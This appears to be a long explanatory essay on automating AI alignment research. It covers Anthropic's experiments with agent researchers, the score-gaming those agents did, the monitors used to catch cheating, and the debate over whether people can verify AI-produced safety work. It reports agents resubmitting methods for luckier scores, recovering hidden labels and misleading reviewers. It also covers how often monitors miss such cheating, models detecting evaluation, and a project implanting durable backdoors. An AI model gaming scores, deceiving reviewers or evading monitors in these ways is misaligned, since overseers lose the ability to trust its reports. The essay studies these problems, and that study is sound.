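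Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no significant improvement. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had a PGR of 0.78, so the trial is weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97. They tried only one way of drawing out the model's initial opinions, and they suspect it was too crude.

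### Gaming that no author predicted

Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the score difficult to game. They checked that a model could not solve the tasks by remembering its training data. In the coding task, they included equal numbers of right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty, so a model could not score well by calling every solution to a hard problem wrong.

The agents gamed the score anyway, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some exploited patterns in the data that were unrelated to the teacher, such as the most common answer to a mathematics problem usually being right. Some repeatedly trained the same method with different random settings and kept the luckiest result. Others recovered a few of the hidden labels from the scoring server, or ran the programs in the coding task to see whether they worked.

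An agent whose user just wants working code should normally run the code to check that it works. Doing so was cheating here because the researchers wanted to learn how to train a student when nobody can check the answers. The score counted correct predictions regardless of how the agent got them.

When Wen and colleagues patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Each task also had a test on less familiar data, but in mathematics and coding this test did not expose the shortcuts, because the same patterns held in that data. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries. Wen and colleagues ran the main search on the chat task, which was the hardest to game, and recommend trying every method on entirely new datasets.

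The agents could submit as often as they liked on the chat task too, so the 0.97 comes from a test they had practised on. The 0.94 on mathematics is more convincing because Wen and colleagues adjusted only the method's settings for the new task.

### Vague directions and detailed plans

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague suggestion to start from. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, and another was to weight some training examples more than others. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still achieved almost three times the human PGR.

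More detailed instructions made the results worse. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing could not first run a small experiment to see whether an idea was worth pursuing. Agents also did much worse when they started from a list of specific ideas Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded good but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to one wasted computing time on it.

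Wen and colleagues made these comparisons during the development stage and did not repeat them at full scale. But the vague suggestions seem to have helped mainly by sending the agents in different directions. The people did not need to know which direction would work.

### Ten failures and a longer specification

In August, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the broader task of training ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, one at a time. They chose failures that already had public benchmarks, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that automated research is more dangerous where only fallible human judgement can catch its errors.

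The process for each failure was as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published methods.
2. Five research agents each chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before they had any results.
3. A monitor, also built on Claude, read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result on a leaderboard that all five agents could see.

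The agents repeated the last four steps for up to 48 hours, or until the score stopped improving. For each benchmark, the score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result the method covered:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

If a model resists 40% of disguised harmful requests before training and 70% afterwards, it has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues then combined three to five benchmarks and added several other requirements, each of which blocks a different way of scoring well without fixing the failure.

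| Part of the evaluation | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks | A method suits the wording of a single test |
| Geometric mean of the results | Big gains on easy benchmarks hide a failure on a hard one |
| Capability limits | The model gets safer by getting less useful |
| Held-out benchmark | A method works only on the benchmarks the agents know about |
| Behavioural audits | A method works on benchmark questions but not in conversation |

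The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. If it closes 10% on the third instead, the geometric mean rises to 43%. An agent therefore gains most by working on its weakest benchmark.

The capability limits came from tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. The audits use a tool called Petri, in which one model invents a new scenario and talks to the trained model, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit, so the audits were the only evaluation that did not affect the selection.

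The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

| Alignment failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursues a score instead of what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
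| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

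For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further tests beat the untrained model in almost all the audits and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and it took them 6.4 hours on average to get there.

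The comparison between people and agents was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal, but could not run it, see a score or revise it. The agents saw the results of about 150 methods per failure and built on whatever worked. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well the winning method performs.

In the deception results, the size of the agents' lead depends heavily on which methods are compared. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages six untested proposals. The best of those six closed 68%, against 82% for the best method in the agents' main run. Both of these methods were based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

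The agents rarely invented a method from scratch. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of their methods were variations on one published technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. Their advantage was that each agent could refine and test such techniques for about $4 an hour, not counting the hardware.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from made little difference to their scores. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began with one of the human ideas and 30 that began without one, and the two groups did about equally well. In another test, five agents working together each received a different human idea. They explored a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better. This fits the April finding that detailed ideas are a poor thing to give agents. It gives less support to the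 April finding that different starting points help, though these agents were newer and started with a survey of the literature.

### What the score let through

The capability limits were looser than they sound, because all of these methods passed despite large drops in some scores. The winning method for each of the ten failures lost points on the instruction-following test, between 9.5 and 12 points in five cases. The method that closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking also lost 10 points in mathematics.

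They passed because the limit rejected a method only if its drop was too large to be due to chance. The instruction-following test had 200 prompts, so its result is uncertain by roughly six points either way, and a model could lose 11 to 13 points before the limit rejected it. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting a drop of three points would take about 16 times as many prompts.

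Any one of the drops could be due to chance, but all ten scores fell, which would happen only about once in 1,000 tries if each score were as likely to rise as to fall. Several of the runs started from the same model, which makes the coincidence somewhat more likely, but the training probably made the models worse at following instructions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another version of the paper, claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

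Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents have only one benchmark to work with. One team optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. Its method also closed 69.4% of the gap on the held-out benchmark. On two other benchmarks that the team had never seen, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so it made the model worse on the second. Anyone who had relied on the held-out benchmark alone would have concluded that the method worked in general.

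The same happened with jailbreaks. Three teams each optimised for a different benchmark, and each improved its score on that benchmark. On held-out benchmarks, the winning methods made almost no difference on average.

Higher scores also did not always mean better behaviour in the audits. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for deception. From the bottom of the leaderboard to the top, their ratings were 8.1, 7.0, 5.4 and 5.7, where lower is better. The untrained model was rated 7.5, so the lowest-ranked method made the model more deceptive, and the winner was no better than a method from the middle. For prompt injection, nearly all of the improvement also came in the lower half of the leaderboard. Eight methods are too few to show that progress stops there, but they give a reason to doubt that the last gains in the score improved behaviour much.

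### How much cheating went unseen

The August design prevented some of the tricks agents used in April. Agents handed over a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they could no longer work out individual labels from the scores. A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of the 39 became a reported method.

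The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this was most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They collected 169 records of research agents cheating and asked AI models to identify the exact commands responsible. The typical record had 264 commands, one of them a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cheats and false alarms, and Opus 4.8 scored lower.

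This was harder than flagging a suspicious run, and Li and colleagues had inserted most of the cheats artificially and made them covert, so it does not follow that the August monitor missed a third of the cheating. They also noticed that agents rarely cheated when explicitly told not to, and the August rules explicitly forbade several kinds of cheating.

### Larger models and a stronger student

In a further test, Chen and colleagues scored ten kinds of harm at once on two larger open models, with 12 agents working on each model for a week. They first had to change the score because the untrained models already behaved well on most of the ten. A plain geometric mean would often have been zero just because one kind of harm had little room to improve. The new score was the geometric mean over the harms that improved, multiplied by the share of harms that improved. If four of the ten improved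 and each closed half its gap, the score was 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%.

They also added three limits. These ruled out models that had started to produce gibberish, which a judge would rate as harmless, models that had become better at detecting when they were being tested, and models that refused harmless requests more often than before. On the smaller of the two models, the highest-scoring method closed 48% of the gap but broke the limit on refusals, while the best method within all the limits closed 21.6%. Without the limit on refusals, the agents would have delivered a model that looked much safer but refused more harmless requests.

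Chen and colleagues then asked whether a weaker model could train a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to train, one that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after its full alignment training.

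That is a striking result for so little data, but the two figures are hard to compare. In this run, Sonnet 5 was optimising for its score on Petri, the audit used as an independent check in the main experiment. Anthropic's own training also has to cover much more than ten failures. Nobody has tested whether the improvement would last through the long reinforcement learning that models undergo for other tasks.

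### Where the work of specification went

Stating the score took much less work than finding the methods by hand would have. The PGR is one line of arithmetic, and the August score fits on a page. People did not have to say how to make a model honest, and when they did suggest methods, their suggestions made no difference. They could also understand the agents' solutions, and Wen and colleagues spent far less time checking them than they would have needed to devise them.

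But a score that fits on a page can depend on years of other people's work. Most of the August benchmarks came from earlier research groups, which had already decided what counts as deception or sycophancy and written the test questions. Chen and colleagues still read about 25 questions and 25 answers from every candidate benchmark to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the behaviour it was meant to measure. Four to six benchmarks for each of ten failures makes between 2,000 and 3,000 items. At a minute each, one person would need about a week to read them, much less time than it takes to build the benchmarks.

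Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues similarly imagine that people will choose or build the benchmarks, agents will find promising methods, and people will refine those methods.

Once benchmarks for deception exist, any number of agents can work on them. But the benchmarks become less useful as models improve and the questions become too easy. People often learn what a new evaluation needs only by watching agents exploit the old one.

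### Can agents design the evaluation?

The obvious next step is to delegate the evaluation as well. Li and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried this with benchmarks for research agents. An agent built ten tasks, other models attempted them, and the agent revised the tasks over ten rounds to make them harder. An AI reviewer checked that the tasks were correct, possible and useful, because the agent could otherwise have made them harder by making them impossible.

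Li and colleagues varied how much a person told the agent at the start. One benchmark tested whether a model can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. Another tested whether the model avoids research ideas that have already failed. The table gives the scores of Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the design. A lower score means a harder benchmark.

| What a person supplied | Answers to reviewers | Failed ideas |
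|---|---|---|
| One sentence on what to measure | 83.1 | 90.7 |
| Detailed specification and selected sources | 65.9 | 84.4 |

When the agent chose its own topic without guidance, Opus 5 scored 98, so the benchmark was nearly useless for telling strong models apart. One sentence of guidance made the benchmark a little better at this, and a detailed specification improved it more. For the models that attempted the tasks during the design, the detailed specification cut scores by 28 to 46.5 points compared with no guidance.

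The experiment was small, with one unguided run, and the detailed specification came with selected sources, so either could have made the difference. The model that built the benchmarks also reviewed them. Still, detailed human guidance helped an agent decide what to measure and how, whereas detailed human ideas did not help Claude find better training methods. Li and colleagues write that they do not yet know how to delegate the judgement of which problems are worth making difficult.

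A more hopeful case comes from *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, in which the alignment team at Arcadia Impact described three of its own projects. The experiments differed from Anthropic's but had a similar set-up, with four to six Claude agents, a hidden test and a leaderboard. In one project, the agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) that would survive later training. Their methods reached the top score almost immediately, so the score could not guide them further. The agents then devised harder tests of their own and found methods that passed them. When the team reran the project, much the same thing happened.

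The team considers this its most successful run and suggests that the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise the score. Where the score could still rise, the agents behaved worse. In a project that its lead researcher thought had gone well, one agent had submitted more than ten near-copies of the same method to take advantage of random variation. A commenter on the post had explicitly told Claude that its real goal was a hidden test and that the visible score was a stand-in, but Claude's last 13 submissions were still the same algorithm with different random settings.

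Even in the successful run, the team had trouble confirming what the agents had done. The agents' reports became harder to understand as the work went on, and by the end even the titles were nearly unreadable.

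## Alignment research without an agreed score

The agents in Anthropic's two experiments had a score to raise, but much alignment research has no agreed score. An agent might propose a theory of why models deceive people, or argue that a training method will still work on systems far more capable than today's. No benchmark can settle whether either claim is right, so people have to judge the work, and alignment researchers have argued for years about whether people are able to.

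### An AI just good enough to help

In *alignment mvp* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made an early case for delegating alignment research to AI. MVP stands for "minimal viable product", the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Leike's version is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things at once. It would not need access to the open internet, and it could withhold some of what it knew, as long as it sometimes told people something helpful.

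The plan relies on people recognising good ideas they did not have themselves. Leike finds it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one, and asks what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of 1,000,000. At ten minutes each, a million ideas would take one person about 80 years to read full-time, so a machine would have to do most of the judging too. If that machine occasionally made a huge mistake, the idea it picked from a million could be worse than the one it picked from 100.

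Leike adds that giving up on delegation would not solve the problem. If people cannot judge an alignment proposal even with help from AI, they will also struggle to adopt good proposals from human researchers. But people who cannot judge a proposal may accept a bad one, and an AI can produce bad proposals much faster than human researchers.

### Yudkowsky's denial and Christiano's reply

Three months later, Yudkowsky denied that people could check the work that matters most. His *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) lists reasons to expect that powerful AI will kill everyone. He assumes that survival requires a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He argues that because people cannot perform such an act today, an AI's plan for one must rely on facts they don't know, so they can't work out all its consequences by reading it. He thinks an AI would be too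 weak to help if people could work out all the consequences of its plan this way.

Elsewhere on the list, he points out that someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody knew then. But that person could build the machine and feel the cold air, just as the woman with the hot bedroom can judge a cooler without understanding compressors. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for plans that people must approve before seeing any results and that would leave nobody alive to try again if they failed.

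He also argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that a system trained on their ratings will learn those errors too. He says the field of AI safety has no "recognition function" for real progress, so another billion dollars in funding would produce mostly noise.

Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called the claim that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment research "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because verifying is much easier than generating in almost every area of research and development. He also rejected the idea of a pivotal act. He argued that AI systems could suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose changes well before they became catastrophically dangerous. No single contribution would have to save the world, so people could check many modest pieces of work instead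 of one incomprehensible plan.

Christiano admitted that he gave few arguments for this, and he conceded a good deal. People usually settle hard disputes about methods by seeing what works. Companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so their failures may not force them to solve it in time. He expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. The difficulties of alignment he lists also include harmful actions whose consequences people could not recognise for many years.

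Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that people must get alignment right the first time a system is powerful enough for failure to be fatal, but Christiano thinks people can learn a great deal from experiments before then. The record of research and development supports him where such experiments exist. It is less relevant to the questions he expects people to settle by reasoning, because engineers normally find out whether a design was good by building it.

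### The ignorant client

Wentworth had argued that buyers overlook the flaws in their air conditioners, and he made a similar argument about buying research in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

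Wentworth thinks people who delegate alignment research to an AI will be like a client who doesn't know what they need, which questions to ask or even which requests make sense. A well-meaning expert might quietly ignore the senseless requests and do something useful, or might guess wrongly what the client wants. A less scrupulous expert might deliver something that only looks right. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle, and making the AI a better expert does little to fix it.

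The sketch is also too optimistic, he says, because it puts a real expert in the room. He quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham on his *design paradox*. A car company that wants beautiful cars can try to hire a great designer, but managers with bad taste cannot recognise one. They would need taste to judge a portfolio, and awards depend largely on fashion and connections. Choosing which behaviour to reward in an AI is like choosing whom to hire, and people who cannot tell expert reasoning from a good imitation will reward both.

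In Wentworth's example, someone asks GPT-3, an early language model, whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed, and it answers yes. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and finds that it is only predicting which words usually follow such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and that they can trust the answer. This is a mistake, because the answer isn't an estimate of whether people would be happy. Wentworth thinks at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, but he expects real mistakes to be subtler. A client who doesn't notice a mistake has no reason to try again, so being able to retry doesn't help.

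Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn more about alignment. Even incomplete knowledge makes her somewhat more likely to notice an error, and knowledge of the particular problem helps more than general experience in the field. He says that how much of the job the client understands will limit what she gets back, but he does not say she must already be able to do all of it herself.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, thinks these warnings are relevant but incomplete. In a review below the essay, she replies that comprehending an idea is easier than inventing it, so people can get some value from outsourcing under "half-plausible conditions". If this were false, she says, someone who had solved alignment could convince people no more easily than someone with a wrong solution, and she doesn't think that is true.

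But her conditions are demanding. People would have to move one step at a time, consider each proposal at length, and have strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. She also considers training an AI to explain its answers as usefully as possible. People could check those explanations on familiar subjects, but could not be sure the AI would explain alignment equally well. A company might also ask its own AI for a plan and carry it out recklessly.

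Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote a widely used cryptography library, argued that people more often accept informal arguments that look good but have hidden flaws than fail to adopt good alignment proposals. Turning an argument into mathematics helps less than one might hope, because someone still has to argue informally that the mathematical terms match what people care about.

Another participant replied that recognising a good cipher is plainly easier than inventing one, and that recognising an attack is easier than finding it. Dai answered with the example of AES, a standard encryption method. He guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, mostly by discovering ways to break bad ones. He added that still nobody can prove AES is secure.

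These claims are compatible. Once cryptographers know the important attacks, they can test any new cipher against them, much as a programmer can reuse a good set of tests. Dai's figure includes the work of discovering those attacks. Anyone who delegates alignment research today has to include the equivalent work, because nobody has a comparable list of the ways an alignment method can fail on a system more capable than its makers.

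### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Much of this dispute concerns alignment research as a whole, but some alignment research is far easier to judge than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example elsewhere | Example in alignment |
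|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | One agreed measurement | Making a language model better at predicting text | Making a model cheat less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, or formal methods such as proof | Biology, physics | Testing whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Philosophy, forecasting the distant future | Arguing that a body of evidence shows a system to be safe |

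Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how people can check it, not how much imagination it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Philosophers rarely have either kind of check, but they often agree on whether an argument is good work, even when they disagree about the conclusion.

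Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about delegating the parts of alignment research that resemble normal science. People have a good record of judging such work, and alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can inspect and alter everything inside a model and run many of their experiments at the speed of a computer.

He also expects this research to help with conceptual work. Large numbers of AI researchers could run experiments on how to judge arguments that nobody can test directly. They could study how a model's behaviour differs between tasks people can check and tasks they cannot, or look inside models for signs of deception. He proposes, for example, keeping recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.

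String theorists already know those results, so they can mark the answers. A similar test for an argument about superintelligence is harder to find. Carlsmith acknowledges this and suggests using narrow philosophical questions on which experts agree, or forecasts of events that happened after a model's training ended. Success on these would be encouraging, but someone would still have to judge how much evidence it provides about the model's arguments on superintelligence.

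Carlsmith argues that people might build an AI that can do conceptual research without first doing much of it themselves, just as they might build one that does physics without first doing much physics. This is his reply to the objection that using AI to develop the methods for trusting AI may seem circular. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a good AI alignment researcher this way. But he grants that deciding whether it is safe to use is partly a conceptual task, because it requires combining many different results into one estimate of risk.

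Carlsmith also points out that people judge work partly by where it came from, which weakens Leike's argument from human proposals to AI ones. A manager reviewing an employee's program may be able to catch honest mistakes but not deliberately hidden ones, and that can be enough if she has good reason to trust the employee. She may have less evidence that an AI is acting in good faith, so she has to check its work more thoroughly.

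Anthropic's experiments are examples of improving a number, but somebody had to choose the numbers. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work, even though it is closely tied to running experiments and is often the hardest part. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) wants many more numerical tasks for AI safety agents, partly to free human researchers for work that is hard to measure, such as judging whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

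### A wrong assessment without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues focus on the task that Carlsmith concedes is partly conceptual. They imagine a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. People and copies of the current agent study the next one and combine their findings into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. An agent schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

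The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring, meaning that about 1% of the agents rated 1% likely to be scheming are in fact scheming. Small risks also accumulate, because each agent helps to assess the next. If every assessment had an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous agent, the chance of at least one mistake in ten generations would be about 18%.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents with no hidden objective could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. An agent could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent, though in that case people would at least know they had failed.

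They trace the danger to fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. These tasks lack clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors in judging them. A task can be fuzzy but easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, for example, but nearly everyone can recognise one. Judging what an experiment on today's models implies about a much more capable system is hard to supervise, because nobody can check the answer by looking.

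Researchers cannot safely give a possibly dangerous system the chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would. They have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model, or experiments on weaker systems, and then judge how well the results predict what the system would do if it had the chance. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the same institute's alignment team, compares this with testing a drug. A Petri dish test is safe but may not predict what the drug does in a person, and the more informative test, giving it to a patient, may kill the patient.

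A company that wants AI to make money has an easier choice. It can let a system trade with pretend money, then a little real money, then more, and learn from each step at a bearable cost. The note's author fears that alignment may have no such gradual path. Whether one exists depends partly on how smoothly AI improves. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, many mistakes should show up while they are still harmless.

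Science has often survived bad judgement because experiments eventually corrected it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. The delay harmed nobody, but a mistaken belief that an AI system is safe could lead its developers to deploy it before any experiment proves them wrong.

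### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also make errors on these tasks, but think an AI's errors will be harder to find, partly because training on human approval leaves in place the errors that people miss.

An AI may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. A reviewer who knows about the problem can rename the file, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues that reviewers would not normally check for.

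The volume of research also makes it harder to check, because agents can write papers faster than people can read them, and hurried reviewers miss more. Some arguments about very capable systems may rest on concepts that people cannot understand at all. Agents may also invent their own measures of alignment, as people invented performance gap recovered (PGR) for weak-to-strong supervision. A flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that tried to raise scores on it.

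Apart from some examples of errors in current models, these are arguments rather than measurements. Bowkis and colleagues do not compare how many errors survive review in human and AI alignment research. The argument about volume is the easiest to accept because it assumes only that reviewers have limited time. The argument about incomprehensible concepts depends much more on what future systems will be like.

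Work that looks routine also requires small judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviour to look for, build a situation that might provoke it, interpret what the model does and decide what to report. Even if people make the final assessment, they rely on hundreds of these choices.

### Ten tests with one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Together the papers are very reassuring if they are independent, but all ten may assume the same theory of how models acquire their character. An error in that theory could undermine all of them.

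A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a system takes ten tests. It passes each with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.3 if it is not, so each pass multiplies the odds that it is safe by 0.9/0.3 = 3. Suppose also that before the tests, people think it equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the tests are independent and the system passes all ten, the odds that it is safe are

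3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a faulty assumption, and that if they do, unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones. A safe system still passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An unsafe system passes all ten with probability

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰,

or about 3.5%. The odds that the system is safe are therefore only about 10 to 1. Its chance of being unsafe is about 9%, instead of one in 59,050.

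| Tests passed | Odds of safety if independent | Odds with a 10% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10.0 to 1 |

With a 10% chance of a shared fault, the odds can't exceed 10 to 1, however many tests the system passes. The first five tests provide almost all the benefit. After that, people would learn much more by examining the shared assumption. If they could reduce the chance that it is faulty from 10% to 1%, the same ten passes would give odds of about 100 to 1.

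The calculation is easy because the size of the shared fault is given. In practice, people may not know that the papers share an assumption, and comparing papers two at a time may not reveal it. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, whether the first lands heads, whether the second lands heads, and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are unrelated, yet together they determine the third. Selecting a few key papers would make the connections simpler, but if an agent selects them, people have to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

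One reader of the paper compared the problem to how banks priced bundles of mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks had estimated how likely borrowers were to default together using data from a period when house prices only rose. Each model fitted its data, so more checks against the same data would not have helped, and the banks' combined position was disastrous once prices fell.

AI safety tests may already share such an assumption, namely that a model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so good at recognising their situation that people are losing the ability to find out how they would behave unobserved. Models would then increasingly seem aligned whether or not they were. If there is a 50% chance that this fault affects all ten tests, passing them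 gives odds of only 2 to 1.

Apollo Research ran into the problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment. That was the right response to a known shared fault, though it depended on the model stating its suspicion.

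### Discounted evidence and bad news

A reader of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues objected that if people know AI-written research contains hidden errors, they can trust it less, so the likelier result is wasted effort rather than false confidence. Agents might produce millions of papers that look as good as human ones, but people would learn only as much from them as from thousands of human papers. That would be disappointing but not dangerous, as long as the people making decisions do trust the research less. A company that wants to release a product may be tempted to trust it too much.

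An engineer who verifies the safety of physical machines offered another objection. In that field, teams list the situations a machine must handle, measure how many the tests cover, and keep searching for situations missing from the list. This makes part of a vague judgement measurable. The engineer conceded that the method does not deal with correlated evidence and works worst when a system behaves differently because someone is testing it.

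Carlsmith points out that automated research can be valuable even if it never shows a system to be safe. It can find evidence of danger, which would give people a reason to slow down or change course. The shared fault also weakens evidence of danger much less than evidence of safety. In the example with ten tests, a safe system fails each test with probability 0.1 and an unsafe one with probability 0.7. If a system failed all ten independent tests, the odds that it is unsafe would be 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, to 1. A 10% chance of the shared fault would lower those odds by only a tenth.

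The difference arises because this fault makes unsafe systems look safe. A fault that made safe systems look unsafe would instead weaken evidence of danger. Still, one case in which an agent sabotages its test, with a record that others can inspect and reproduce, may be more informative than many tests in which nothing happens. People who delegate the search for such cases need to recognise a failure when they see one, which is much easier than recognising that no failures remain.

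If people did all the research themselves, they would also share assumptions and overlook errors, so it makes sense to compare delegation with human research rather than with perfect research. But this doesn't show that either method is reliable enough for deciding whether to deploy a system that could do irreversible harm.

### What the laboratories say now

Leike, now at Anthropic, is more optimistic than he was in 2022, but he accepts much of the diagnosis. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he writes that his team devoted much of its oversight research in 2025 to hard fuzzy tasks but has made little progress on them. He counts automated alignment research among these tasks. He also says that current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what models produce, and that many of these methods will not work the same way once people can't.

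He still thinks the obstacle may not be decisive. Researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, including weak-to-strong supervision and the behaviour of released models. Elsewhere they could write down criteria, let agents optimise for them, and revise the criteria when the agents find loopholes. Decisions that need research taste take up only a small share of his team's time. If models lack taste, developers could train them on examples of it, or let them try many things, filter the results and replicate the most interesting findings repeatedly.

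These workarounds would help with some errors more than others. Repeating an experiment can expose a lucky result, but if copies of one model repeat it under the same mistaken assumption, they will probably get the same wrong answer. Filtering the results requires some of the taste that the models lack. A decision that takes an hour can determine whether the next month's work is worth doing, so the time people spend on such decisions is a poor measure of their importance.

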